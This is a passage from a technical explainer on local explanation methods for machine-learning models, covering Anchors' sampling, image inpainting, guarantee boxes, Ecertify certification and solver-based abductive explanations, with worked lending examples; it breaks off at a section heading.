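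The language model can fill all the gaps at once, choosing each word independently, or fill them one at a time, which is slower but lets each new word fit the previous ones. To save time when filling all the gaps at once, Alibi can generate 100 samples from only ten patterns of hidden words. This can make the samples less varied, according to its documentation. Reusing patterns also weakens the statistical guarantee, because the confidence bounds in Anchors treat samples as independent. Samples with the same words hidden are likely to receive similar predictions, so 100 samples from ten patterns contain less information than 100 independent ones.

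### What the released code does to a sentence

Lopardo and colleagues found that the code accompanying the original Anchors paper, as of February 2023, differs from the paper's description. The code uses the placeholder by default and offers BERT as an alternative, but it doesn't offer the similar-word swaps that the paper describes. It also looks for the shortest sufficiently precise rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage can be slow to compute.

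For each word outside the anchor, the code first draws the number of copies to alter and then picks which copies. Lopardo and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to giving each of these words an independent one-in-two chance of becoming "UNK" in each copy.

To work out which anchors this sampling produces, they made several assumptions. The classifier has two classes, and it sees a text only through its word counts, weighted by how rare each word is. This scheme is called TF-IDF. If a word occurs m times in the text, and in n of the N documents in a reference collection, its value is

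m × v, where v = ln((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1

The factor v is the word's inverse document frequency. In a collection of 1,000 documents, v is about 7.2 for a word in one document and 1.7 for a word in half of them. "UNK" occurs in none, so for this kind of classifier, replacing a word with "UNK" is the same as deleting it. They also assumed an exhaustive search in place of the bandit algorithm. This search checks every possible anchor, keeps those that are precise enough, and picks the most precise of the shortest ones.

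Under these assumptions, a word that the classifier ignores can't appear in the anchor. Dropping it would shorten the anchor without changing the precision, so the search would have chosen the shorter version. Anchors from the released code, however, can include such words. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" zero weight in a classifier and ran the default code 100 times. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, wrongly suggesting that the classifier used it. The researchers suspect that the approximate search is responsible.

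Sampling can also make the explanation omit a word that the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor consists of those two words. If a review contains "very" m times and the anchor omits it, at least one copy remains after the deletions with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. This is 0.94 for four copies, just below the usual threshold of 0.95, and 0.97 for five. Adding a fifth "very" to the review therefore removes the word from the anchor, leaving only "good". The released code usually gave this result in repeated runs.

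LIME's sampler deletes all copies of a word together. If Anchors did the same, "very" would be missing from half the samples no matter how many times it appeared in the review, and the anchor would have to include the word.

### Linear classifiers and neural networks

A linear classifier multiplies each word's value by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Let λ₀ be the constant term in this sum and λⱼ the weight of word j. The word occurs mⱼ times in the review, and the anchor fixes aⱼ of those occurrences. Each of the others survives half the time, so across the samples the total has

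mean = λ₀ + ½ Σ λⱼvⱼ(mⱼ + aⱼ)

variance = ¼ Σ λⱼ²vⱼ²(mⱼ − aⱼ)

When the review has many different words, the total roughly follows a normal distribution. The anchor's precision is then about Φ(mean/√variance), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Lopardo and colleagues proved that an exhaustive search using this approximation adds words in decreasing order of λⱼvⱼ until the precision reaches the threshold. The search never includes a word that counts against the prediction. The proof requires that the constant term isn't too negative, and the approximation applies to anchors that contain at most half of the review. The order can differ from ranking by weight alone. In the collection of 1,000 documents, a word with a weight of 1 that occurs in a single document scores 7.2, while a word with a weight of 3 that occurs in half of them scores 5.1. How often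 a word occurs in the review doesn't affect its place in the order.

They also proved a bound on the error of the normal approximation, but it is too loose to be useful for ordinary reviews. Even in the most favourable case, the bound is 7.15/√d for a text with d different words, so guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would take more than 20,000 different words. The restaurant reviews in their experiments averaged 11 words. Their simulations provide better evidence for the approximation, which fitted well even for short texts.

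They tested the predicted order with the released code, using logistic regressions trained on restaurant reviews, Yelp reviews and film reviews from IMDB. They compared each anchor with the same number of words from the top of the λⱼvⱼ ranking, and measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurants, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For reviews that the classifier called positive with a probability below 75%, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When the classifier is very confident, many short anchors pass the threshold, and the code picks among them more or less at random, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau explain in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023). The anchor that a user sees for a confident prediction may therefore be one of many equally good ones.

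A neural network has no fixed weight for each word, but small changes to a given text affect its output roughly linearly. Lopardo and colleagues therefore replaced λⱼ with the rate at which the network's output changes with the value of word j. For networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive reviews, and between 0.68 and 0.83 over those with a predicted probability below 75%. They have no proof for neural networks. All the networks took TF-IDF values as input, which discard word order, so the pattern may not carry over to modern language models.

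Finally, they repeated the three-layer test on 50 restaurant reviews with BERT's replacements instead of the placeholder. The overlap was 0.83, so the order of the words stayed mostly the same. But the anchors were longer, and using BERT was ten times slower.

### Images

For images, Alibi can paste another photograph over the patches outside the rule, as the original method does, or fill each patch with its average colour. Neither result looks like a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues called their own image distribution "quite unrealistic" and warned against using it to compare explanations across images.

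*GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) instead used realistic completions from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to turn random numbers into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. To complete a picture, GANchors generates an image from random numbers and measures how much it differs from the patches in the rule. It adjusts the numbers until the difference is below a threshold, then pastes the original patches on top. Different starting numbers lead to different completions.

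They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with 99% accuracy. They used one image of each digit, cut into 15 patches, and ran each method three times. Their first version took 35 minutes per explanation. The table shows two faster versions next to the original method. "Learned starts" means another network suggests good starting values.

| How the other patches are filled | Precision | Patches in the anchor | Minutes per explanation |
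|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted images | 0.982 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| GAN, random starts | 0.987 | 1.87 | 4.46 |
| GAN, learned starts | 0.993 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

David and colleagues point out that the shorter anchors, though they look like an improvement, also weaken the explanation. If a patch contains a curve that occurs only in a handwritten 2, nearly every realistic completion is a 2, and the classifier labels it as a 2. The anchor's precision then mainly measures how well the classifier recognises 2s. The classifier's decision might not depend on the curve at all, only on other pixels that occur with it. The higher precision isn't evidence of a better rule either, because the precisions are measured over different distributions.

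Crude fillings also cause problems. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LIME to explain why a classifier labelled a picture "band-aid". They tried eight plain-colour fillings, including black and several kinds of average colour, and none of the explanations ranked the plaster as the most important patch. A filling close to the original colour hides very little, and the outline of a filled patch can reveal what was there. The plaster ranked first when they filled the patches with LaMa, a neural network that completes images.

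A good image completer can also redraw the hidden object. In a picture of rose hips, traces of the fruit remained around the edge of the hidden patch, and LaMa redrew the fruit from them. The classifier stayed confident, so the fruit would have seemed unimportant. When Lindl and colleagues hid an extra 8 pixels around the patch, LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

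They also measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a vision network extracts from real and altered images. Lower scores mean more realistic images. LaMa scored 6.7 and average colours scored 30.5, but DeepFill, an older generative completer, scored 56.5, so using a generative model doesn't guarantee realistic samples. Results also vary with the kind of picture. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four completers for explaining a seal detector, where LaMa often produced unrealistic or incomplete fillings and Stable Diffusion looked the most reliable.

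### Realistic samples or revealing ones

Realistic neighbours are the natural choice for predicting what the model will do in use. A model can behave differently on artificial samples than on real data, so a rule with a precision of 0.95 on artificial loan applicants may be less precise on the lender's actual customers.

But in realistic samples, features that usually occur together stay together, so their effects are hard to separate. When debts never exceed half of income, the rule "income ≥ 50" predicts the lender's decisions very well but doesn't show that the model uses debt. If someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 45 then applies, the rule predicts approval, but the model rejects the application.

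Unrealistic samples can break such links. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that answers questions about pictures. When asked which animal was in a photograph, the model answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Nobody would ask this, but the answer shows that the model's output depended little on the rest of the question. They also found composite images that a classifier confidently labelled "beagle" even though the dog was under water or had a human body. A generator of realistic dog photographs would be unlikely to produce such images, so it would not have revealed how little of a dog photograph is enough for the classifier to give that label.

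An explanation built from unrealistic samples may describe only how the model reacts to such samples. David and colleagues note that an anchor found with pasted images can result from accidental patterns in those images. If a feature enters the anchor only when the samples are unrealistic, the model may depend on that feature in a way that is hard to see in real data, or the samples may have made the model's predictions unreliable. Changing only that feature in a few real inputs would help to distinguish these two explanations.

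More realistic samples can make anchors shorter or longer. Completing digits with a GAN made them shorter, while filling in words with BERT made them longer. This is probably because a distinctive stroke largely determines the rest of a digit, while a sentence with one fixed word can still express praise or complaint.

### Sufficiency and necessity

An anchor is a set of conditions that is nearly sufficient for a prediction. A single feature can also be sufficient or necessary to some degree. Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, measure both by changing the feature in neighbouring inputs. For sufficiency, they take neighbours that differ from the instance in both the prediction and the feature's value, give them the instance's value, and count how many switch to the instance's prediction. For necessity,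 they take neighbours that share the instance's prediction and feature value, change the value, and count how many no longer get that prediction.

In the lending example with independent debts, the choice of neighbours reverses which feature seems more important. If the analyst takes all refused applicants, the model approves 73% of them when they are given the instance's income of 70, but only 16% when they are given its debt of 20, so income seems far more important. Among refused applicants with incomes between 50 and 90, the model approves 44% when they are given the income and all of them when they are given the debt. This happens because most refused applicants have incomes too low for a smaller debt to help, but those near the instance do not.

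Pawar and colleagues tested how well the explanation methods LIME, SHAP and DiCE rank features by these measures. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. DiCE looks for small changes that would alter the prediction, and Pawar and colleagues ranked its features by how often they changed across 200 such alternatives. They used a linear classifier and medical records on cervical cancer, heart disease and diabetes.

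SHAP's rankings agreed best with both measures when all the neighbours had a different prediction from the instance and many shared most of its feature values. For sufficiency, the rank correlation was about 30% higher than with SHAP's standard neighbours. On the heart disease data, the correlation averaged 0.62 when all the neighbours had a different prediction and 0.21 when all had the same one. LIME needs both classes to fit its surrogate and did best with equal numbers of each, which raised its correlation with sufficiency by 33%. For DiCE, the best choice of neighbours raised the correlation by 150%.

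Some of this agreement follows from the definitions, because the sufficiency measure uses only neighbours with a different prediction, and a method that uses the same kind of neighbour should agree with it more. Pawar and colleagues also chose the number 200 for DiCE because it gave the best correlation. They treated features as independent and used only one type of classifier, so the exact gains may not hold elsewhere. But because a linear classifier applies the same weights to every patient, the changes in ranking must come mainly from the choice of neighbours.

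### Local rules that contradict each other

Neighbourhoods overlap, so two similar people can each receive a rule that is accurate close to them, but the two rules can predict different outcomes for somebody in between. Siala and colleagues counted a conflict between anchors whenever a permissible input could satisfy both rules. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, consider only actual data points, so they don't count an overlap that contains no data.

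Let Cᵢ be the set of data points that rule i covers, and let N be the k data points nearest to the instance that rule i explains. The overlap between rules i and j is

|Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ ∩ N| / |(Cᵢ ∪ Cⱼ) ∩ N|

or the share of nearby points covered by either rule that both rules cover. The rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and their overlap is at least a threshold τ. Bobek and Mozolewski multiply the overlap by a weight between 0.5 and 1, which is higher if the rules use the same features and also depends on how confident they are. They add up the results for all the neighbours whose rules contradict rule i, and divide by k. They call this score CC-EDU, for conflict-conditioned empirical disagreement under uncertainty. For example, if one neighbour in ten has a contradicting rule, with an overlap of 0.25 and the maximum weight, the score is 0.025.

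To repair a contradiction, they take the points that both rules cover and find the single feature and cut-off that best separate the conflicting predictions. They then add this condition to the rule that is too general, provided the narrowed rule still covers the instance it explains. In the lending example, "income at least 70" predicts approval and conflicts with "income below 75 and debt at least 45", which predicts refusal. Adding "debt below 45" to the approval rule removes the conflict and raises the rule's precision from 0.967 to 0.991, but lowers its coverage from 0.30 to 0.27.

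Narrowing a rule can raise the score, although Bobek and Mozolewski state that it never can. Suppose one rule covers ten nearby points, another covers five, and two points are in both. The overlap is 2/13, or 0.15. If the repair narrows the first rule to one of the shared points, the overlap becomes 1/5, or 0.20.

In their experiments, the average score fell on all six datasets. The reductions ranged from 5.7% to 13.5%, with a mean of 10.6%, so most of the measured contradiction remained. They tested rules from LUX, which fits small decision trees to artificial neighbours, but did not test Anchors. They tried 1,350 combinations of dataset, k and LUX's own locality setting, all with τ set to 0.01, and did not test how much the results depend on τ.

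They also checked whether the repair made the rules less accurate by letting all the rules vote on each data point and comparing the result with the true label. The F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, barely changed, from 0.748 to 0.749. Bobek and Mozolewski call this predictive fidelity, but it compares the rules with the true labels instead of with the black box's predictions, so it doesn't establish that the repaired rules describe the black box as well as the old ones did.

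This difference matters most in the case study, where the repair had a much larger effect. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees, recognised the operating states of a coal-cutting machine from its sensor readings. Experts had already written rules for these states, and the repair could narrow LUX's rules but not theirs. The contradiction score fell by 69% and the F1 score rose by 15%. The repaired explanations agreed better with the experts' rules, which could make the explanations easier to accept. But if the random forest itself departs from the experts' rules in some situations, a contradiction may accurately reflect that, and the repair would remove it.

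## Measuring how far a surrogate explanation can be trusted

The tangent to the curve x² at x = 1 is the line 2x − 1, and it differs from the curve by (x − 1)². If an error of up to 0.04 is acceptable, the line can replace the curve only between x = 0.8 and x = 1.2. LIME gives its users something like the tangent, but doesn't give the range where it is accurate enough. Several newer methods take a finished surrogate and query the black box to look for this range.

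Anchors looks for conditions under which the prediction stays the same, whereas here the prediction may change as long as the surrogate's output changes with it. An anchor is the special case in which the surrogate is constant.

### Guarantee boxes

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, describe the range as a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Let f be the black box and g the surrogate. They call g faithful at a point if it differs from f by less than a tolerance ε. The purity of a box B is the share of its volume where g is faithful:

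purity(B) = Pr[ |f(z) − g(z)| < ε ], for z drawn uniformly from B

Purity resembles the precision of an anchor, but the samples always come uniformly from the box, so purity doesn't depend on a data distribution. The maximum box is the largest one by volume that contains the instance and has a purity of at least ρ. It can't extend past the smallest and largest values in the data, which stops it from growing forever along a feature that doesn't matter. For the tangent, the maximum box with a purity of 1 is 0.4 wide, and lowering ρ to 0.99 adds only 0.004 to its width.

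To certify a box, they draw random points from it and accept it only if g is faithful at every one. With a confidence of 1 − δ, the number of clean samples they need is

M = ⌈ log δ / log ρ ⌉

For a purity of 99% at 99% confidence, M is 459. The same formula gives the 59 matching samples that certify an anchor at 95%. As with anchors, a box that only just qualifies seldom passes, and one with a purity of 99.5% passes about one time in ten. The boxes that pass are usually much purer than required, with a measured purity of around 99.99%.

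When a box fails, the unfaithful samples show where it has to shrink, and the next candidate gets a fresh set of samples. To allow for repeated testing, Havasi and colleagues use a smaller δ for each test, so that the values add up to the original δ. By the hundredth test, a box needs about 1,340 clean samples instead of 459.

### Building the box feature by feature

They propose candidates by adapting an algorithm that Eckstein and colleagues published in 2002. Given sets of faithful and unfaithful points, the algorithm looks for the box that contains the most faithful points and no unfaithful ones. Applying it to all the features at once works badly, because even thousands of samples leave enormous gaps in a 30-dimensional space. The algorithm extends the box across those gaps, and the resulting purity is almost always close to zero.

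Havasi and colleagues instead split the features in half at random, and keep splitting until each group has one feature. For each feature, they find the interval over which the surrogate stays faithful while the other features are fixed at the instance's values. They then merge the groups, letting one more feature vary at a time and testing a new box at each step. A merged box must stay within the limits already found for its parts, which keeps the search space small.

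This works best if the largest box for a set of features always fits inside the largest boxes for its subsets. For models where that isn't true, the method may return a smaller box than necessary. The purity guarantee still holds, because the final box has to pass its own test.

### Why the largest box can be out of reach

Havasi and colleagues also proved that the number of queries needed to find the largest box can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose, for example, that there are four features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the instance is at 0 on all of them. Suppose also that the surrogate is faithful as long as at most one feature exceeds ½. The largest fully faithful box spans 0 to 1 on one feature and 0 to ½ on the other three, so its volume is 1/8.

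Now suppose that, for exactly one pair of features, the surrogate is also faithful when both exceed ½ and the others don't. The largest box then extends to 1 in both of these features and has a volume of 1/4. There are six possible pairs, and each query can test only one of them, so the only way to find the right pair is to check them one at a time.

The special group contains half of the D features, so there are 252 possible groups for 10 features, about 185,000 for 20 and 155 million for 30. A search needs about half that many queries on average. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the problem is infeasible even for 10 to 30 features. Their argument supports this for 30 features but not for 10, where the search needs far fewer queries than the roughly 50,000 their own method uses. The problem may be harder at 10 features than the bound implies, but the proof doesn't show this. If the method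 misses the largest box, the user still gets a valid box, just a smaller one, so the guarantee holds.

### How large the boxes are

The experiments used random forests trained on five standard datasets, with ρ set to 0.99 and δ to 0.01. The surrogate was either a logistic regression or a small decision tree. One baseline was a ball around the instance that grows until it fails the test. Another was a greedy box that pushes its sides outwards step by step. The table compares the guarantee box with the greedy box for the logistic regression. The width is an average per feature, calculated from the reported volumes.

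| Dataset | Features | Width relative to greedy box | Queries, guarantee box | Queries, greedy box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 1.4 times | 16,000 | 187,000 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 2.7 times | 52,000 | 498,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.9 times | 70,000 | 688,000 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 2.8 times | 75,000 | 678,000 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 3.1 times | 245,000 | 1,700,000 |

The ball used 55,000 to 67,000 queries and had the smallest volume on every dataset. Volume alone is a poor measure of usefulness, since a large box may contain hardly any real cases. On artificial data with ten features and five clusters, the guarantee box contained 53% of the instance's cluster, the greedy box 14% and the ball 0.5%. When the black box was a neural network, the guarantee box contained 32%.

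In another experiment, Havasi and colleagues used a surrogate that gave no weight to an important feature. They compared an honest case, where the black-box model also ignored the feature, with a dishonest case, where the model used it. On all five datasets, the boxes were wide along that feature in the honest case and much narrower in the dishonest one. The separation would be less clean in ordinary use, because the experiment excluded instances where the surrogate stayed faithful to the dishonest model over more than 30% of the feature's range. A wide box is good evidence that the surrogate is right to ignore the feature, but a narrow box may only mean that the search did badly, as happened once in the honest case on the Boston data.

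### Where the exceptions are

Allowing a few exceptions makes a much bigger difference with many features than it did for the tangent. In one test with 30 features, the surrogate was faithful whenever the absolute values of 15 of them added up to less than 7.5. The largest box without exceptions keeps each of these 15 between −0.5 and 0.5. With exceptions allowed, the method found boxes with about 50 times that volume, an increase that requires widening each of the 15 intervals by only 30%. The exceptions are in the corners, where many features are far from zero at once.

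In that test the exceptions are far from the instance, but purity doesn't guarantee this. With seven features, shrinking a box centred on the instance to half its width in every direction leaves 1/128 of the volume, or 0.8%. A surrogate could be wrong everywhere in the smaller box and the full box could still have a purity of 99%. The certificate doesn't rule this out, although it would be odd for a surrogate to fail exactly where it was fitted.

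In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) found a milder form of this problem. He trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and picked 50 instances near its decision boundary. For each, he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 altered copies and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over all the copies but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the instance. Only 4.3% of the copies were that close, so they barely affected the average. The surrogate's error was 74% lower overall than the error from always predicting the average probability, but only 26% lower near the instance. Surrogates may do better away from a decision boundary, where the model's output changes less.

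A more flexible surrogate might stay faithful over a larger region. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replaced LIME's straight line with splines, which can bend, and drew the samples directly from a ball around the instance. This reduced the root mean square error by 32% on average compared with other local methods. But such an average can hide errors close to the instance.

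### Ecertify

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents Ecertify, a method that looks for the largest cube centred on the instance, with half-width w, in which an explanation's fidelity is at least a threshold θ everywhere. The explanation makes predictions, and its fidelity at each point is usually measured as 1 minus the absolute difference between its output and the model's.

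Ecertify queries points in a cube. If none violates the threshold, it doubles the half-width. If one does, it tries a half-width between that of the last certified cube and the distance to the violation. For the tangent, θ is 0.96 and the correct half-width is 0.2. Suppose the search certifies 0.15, doubles it to 0.3 and finds a violation at a distance of 0.27. It next tries the midpoint, 0.21. If it then finds a violation at 0.205, it tries 0.1775, and so on towards 0.2. Each time, it queries only the part of the new cube that lies outside the last certified one. This reduces the number of queries, but any violation it misses in an inner part stays in the certified region permanently.

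Dhurandhar and colleagues offer three ways to spend a budget of Q queries on a region:

- The uniform strategy spreads all the queries at random.
- The incremental strategy picks random centres and samples around each, then repeats this with twice as many centres and fewer samples per centre.
- The adaptive strategy also starts from random centres, but repeatedly drops the half with the better fidelity and samples more heavily around the rest.

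For the uniform strategy they proved a simple bound. The probability that the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true lowest fidelity is at least

1 − exp(−QF)

where F is the share of the region's volume in which fidelity is within ε of its lowest value. F is the size of the target that random queries have to hit. If ε reaches exactly up to the threshold, F is the share of the volume that violates it. Suppose that share is 0.1%. Then 1,000 queries find a violation about 63% of the time, and certify the invalid region the other 37%. It takes about 3,000 queries to find a violation 95% of the time and 4,600 for 99%.

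Nobody knows F in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they have sampled, but if the queries missed a small pocket of low fidelity, the estimate misses it too. The calculated probability can then be close to 1 for a cube that isn't valid. Another of their bounds avoids F and uses the gap between the two lowest fidelities found:

(1 + gap/ε)^(−d/2)

where d is the number of features. It holds only in the limit of many queries, and it weakens quickly as features are added. With a gap of 0.001 and an ε of 0.01, it is 62% for 10 features and below 1% for 100.

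The result is safer to read as a statement about volume. If 1,000 uniform queries in a region chosen beforehand all meet the threshold, then with 95% confidence less than 0.3% of the region's volume violates it. This is a claim about purity, like the one for guarantee boxes, and is weaker than Ecertify's stated goal of a cube with no violations.

### Accuracy and running time

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested Ecertify on an artificial function whose correct half-width is 1/d. They compared it with ZO⁺, their adaptation of an existing toolbox that searches for a function's minimum using only queries. The table gives the average half-width found with 10,000 queries per region and the time taken in seconds.

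| Features | Correct | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | ZO⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.4 s) | 0.117 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (15 s) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 (0.6 s) | 0.01 (1.7 s) | 0.01 (0.5 s) | 0.009 (56 s) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 (0.6 s) | 0.001 (14 s) | 0.0009 (5 s) | 0.001 (289 s) |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 (5 s) | 0.000091 (113 s) | 0.000094 (88 s) | 0.000093 (4,385 s) |

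All the strategies came close to the correct answer, but ZO⁺ was much slower. With only ten queries per region and 10,000 features, ZO⁺ also returned a cube 60 times too wide, while Ecertify's cubes were somewhat too narrow.

The accuracy with many features is surprising because the violations in this test begin in two opposite corners of the cube. With 100 features, a cube twice the correct width violates the threshold in less than a trillionth of its volume, so 10,000 uniform queries would almost certainly miss the violations. The rule for shrinking the cube probably explains the accuracy. After a violation, Ecertify sets the new upper limit to the smallest of the violating point's coordinates that lie outside the certified cube. If the search starts with a half-width of 1, the smallest of 100 random coordinates is about 0.01 on average, which happens to be the correct answer here.

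Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the mean and the largest coordinate, but the cubes were then too wide with many features. The test therefore shows that Ecertify shrinks the cubes conservatively, but not that it can detect violations in the corners. On a function with a different correct width, the same rule could give a cube that is far too small or still too large.

They also applied Ecertify to LIME and SHAP on two image datasets and two tabular ones. The cubes for LIME were typically much wider than those for SHAP. SHAP usually matches the model exactly at the instance, while LIME may be slightly inaccurate there but more accurate than SHAP further away. For one loan applicant, LIME's fidelity at the instance was 0.87, above the threshold of 0.75, and its cube was wider than SHAP's. For another, LIME's fidelity was below the threshold even at the instance, so LIME had no valid region,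 but SHAP had one.

A wide region makes it possible to reuse an explanation for similar people. On the loan data, the whole dataset could be explained with about a tenth as many explanations and less than 20% of the queries that LIME would normally need. A person counted as covered if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest were within the cube's limits. This test ignored the other features, so many of the people it covered were outside the cube and the certificate didn't apply to them, although the fidelity mostly stayed above the threshold when it was checked.

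### Boxes in which the prediction stays the same

Related methods also look for boxes in which the prediction is constant, as Anchors does, but they can place the limits anywhere instead of at preset cuts. In the lending example, the largest box in which the model approves everyone contains applicants with incomes of at least 65 and debts of at most 35. It covers 24.5% of applicants, slightly more than the 24% covered by "income ≥ 70 and debt ≤ 40".

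Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *MAIRE*, find such a box by gradient ascent, which adjusts the limits in small steps that increase coverage. Coverage and precision normally jump as single data points enter or leave the box, which leaves no slope to follow, so MAIRE replaces the jumps with steep curves. In their tests, the smoothed coverage was close to the real one, but the smoothed precision was not. Its mean squared error on the income data was 0.32, a typical error of more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To reduce the effect of this error, MAIRE also calculates the real precision at each step, and adds the smoothed version to its objective only when the real one falls below the threshold. Gradient ascent can also get stuck when an instance lies beside a rectangular region of the other class. Small steps may then be unable to improve either a tall box or a wide one, and MAIRE may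 return the smaller of the two.

On three tabular datasets, a set of MAIRE boxes covered more unseen cases than the same number of anchors or LIME explanations. But Sharma and colleagues calculate coverage and precision from data points, so they don't check the parts of a box that contain no data.

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) aims for boxes without exceptions. In its example, a 22-year-old woman asks for a loan of €4,000 over 30 months, and the model rates it a moderate risk. The box shows that the rating would stay the same for amounts from €4,000 to €5,389 and terms from 26 to 33 months, even if other features also changed within their limits. If only the amount changed, it could range from €2,127 to €8,424 without affecting the rating. The lending example shows the same difference between changing one feature and changing several. An applicant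 with an income of 70 and a debt of 20 would still be approved if income fell to 50 or debt rose to 40, but not if both happened.

Three adapted box-finding methods, including MAIRE, had better coverage and precision than Anchors on six datasets and needed far fewer queries, 184 on average compared with about 26,000. However, the boxes reflected the training data more than the model. A box is maximal if it can't grow in any direction without including a point that has a different prediction. The boxes from MaxBox, the most precise method, were maximal 60% of the time when checked against the training data, but only 6% of the time when checked against new points drawn uniformly.

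Dandl and colleagues therefore added a repair step that samples thin slices of the box, removes those with wrong predictions and adds clean ones from outside. This improved every method and made their results more alike, but it needed about 57,000 extra queries per box. They judged each slice by 100 samples. Even if all 100 are clean, this shows only that the slice is at least 97% pure, at 95% confidence, so the boxes can still contain exceptions. They also suggested using the same search to find where a LIME surrogate stays close to its model, which is the problem guarantee boxes address.

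### Violations too small to hit

These calculations assume that the person checking can query the model on any input. Customers who see only the decisions and explanations given to real people have to wait for cases to fall inside the region. If one applicant in a thousand falls inside it, collecting 459 such cases takes about 459,000 applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the amount of data such an outside audit needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of cases in the region. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With ten features, that is at most one case in 19,683.

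Free queries remove this obstacle, but they can still miss a violation with a small enough volume. Suppose a model has a planted trigger, a particular combination of 20 yes/no features that reverses the prediction. About one random input in a million has this combination, so finding it with 95% probability would take about 3.1 million queries. Every further feature in the trigger doubles that number. Ecertify's adaptive strategy helps if fidelity declines gradually towards a violation, because low values then show where to search, but there is no such decline near a trigger. Dhurandhar and colleagues show that F is zero if the violations have no volume, for example if they occur only at a single exact value of a continuous feature. The bound then gives no guarantee, however many queries are made.

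Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that differ only in their use of one feature, which is always zero in the test data. The models have identical accuracy and confidence on that data, yet one goes wrong when the feature is active. They conclude that no test based on those predictions can tell the models apart, and that detecting the difference requires access to the model's inner workings. Someone who can choose the queries could also detect it by switching the feature on. This is easy for a single feature, but for an unknown combination of many features it again takes millions of queries.

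Knowing something about the model in advance can rule out small violations. If its output changes by at most l per unit of distance, and a linear explanation has slope α and matches the model at the instance, Dhurandhar and colleagues show that fidelity stays above θ within a distance of

(1 − θ) / (‖α‖ + l)

without any queries. The guarantee has no exceptions, but it can be very cautious. Between 0 and 2, the slope of x² is at most 4 and the tangent's slope is 2, so the formula certifies a distance of 0.04/6, or about 0.007, when the correct answer is 0.2. A limit on curvature does better. Knowing that the second derivative never exceeds 2 is enough to recover the full 0.2. Günther and colleagues similarly proved that explanations based on a model's slope are informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be low. Queries alone cannot supply such a limit, because a black box may bend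 sharply between any two points that somebody has tested.

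## Checking a rule against every input it covers

Random queries can miss a small cluster of exceptions to a rule. Someone who can see the model's inner workings can instead translate the model into logical constraints and give these to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist.

To check a rule, the solver searches for an input that satisfies the rule but receives a different prediction from the instance. For the lender's rule "income ≥ 70", it looks for an income between 70 and 100 and a debt between 0 and 50 whose difference is below 30. It might return the counterexample of an income of 72 and a debt of 48. If the rule also requires a debt of at most 40, the difference can't fall below 30, so the constraints contradict each other and the solver proves that no counterexample exists. The proof covers every applicant who satisfies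 the rule, without testing each one.

In the worst case the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the approach suits some models much better than others.

### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of features that gives the worst-case guarantee defined earlier. If these features keep the instance's values, the prediction stays the same whatever the other features are. The set is also minimal, meaning that removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. It need not be the smallest possible set, and a single prediction can have many abductive explanations.

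To find a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, an algorithm starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. After each attempt, a solver searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, the feature stays out; otherwise, it goes back in. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) explains that one pass is enough because fixing extra features can never break the guarantee. Twenty features therefore take twenty calls to the solver, instead of one for each of about a million possible subsets.

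The explanation for the applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 20 needs both income and debt. An income of 70 doesn't guarantee approval, because the debt could be 45, and a debt of 20 doesn't guarantee it, because the income could be 40. The abductive explanation is therefore "income is 70 and debt is 20", which is correct but applies only to people with exactly those figures. Explanations that allow a range of values avoid this problem.

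### A pit viper and a toad

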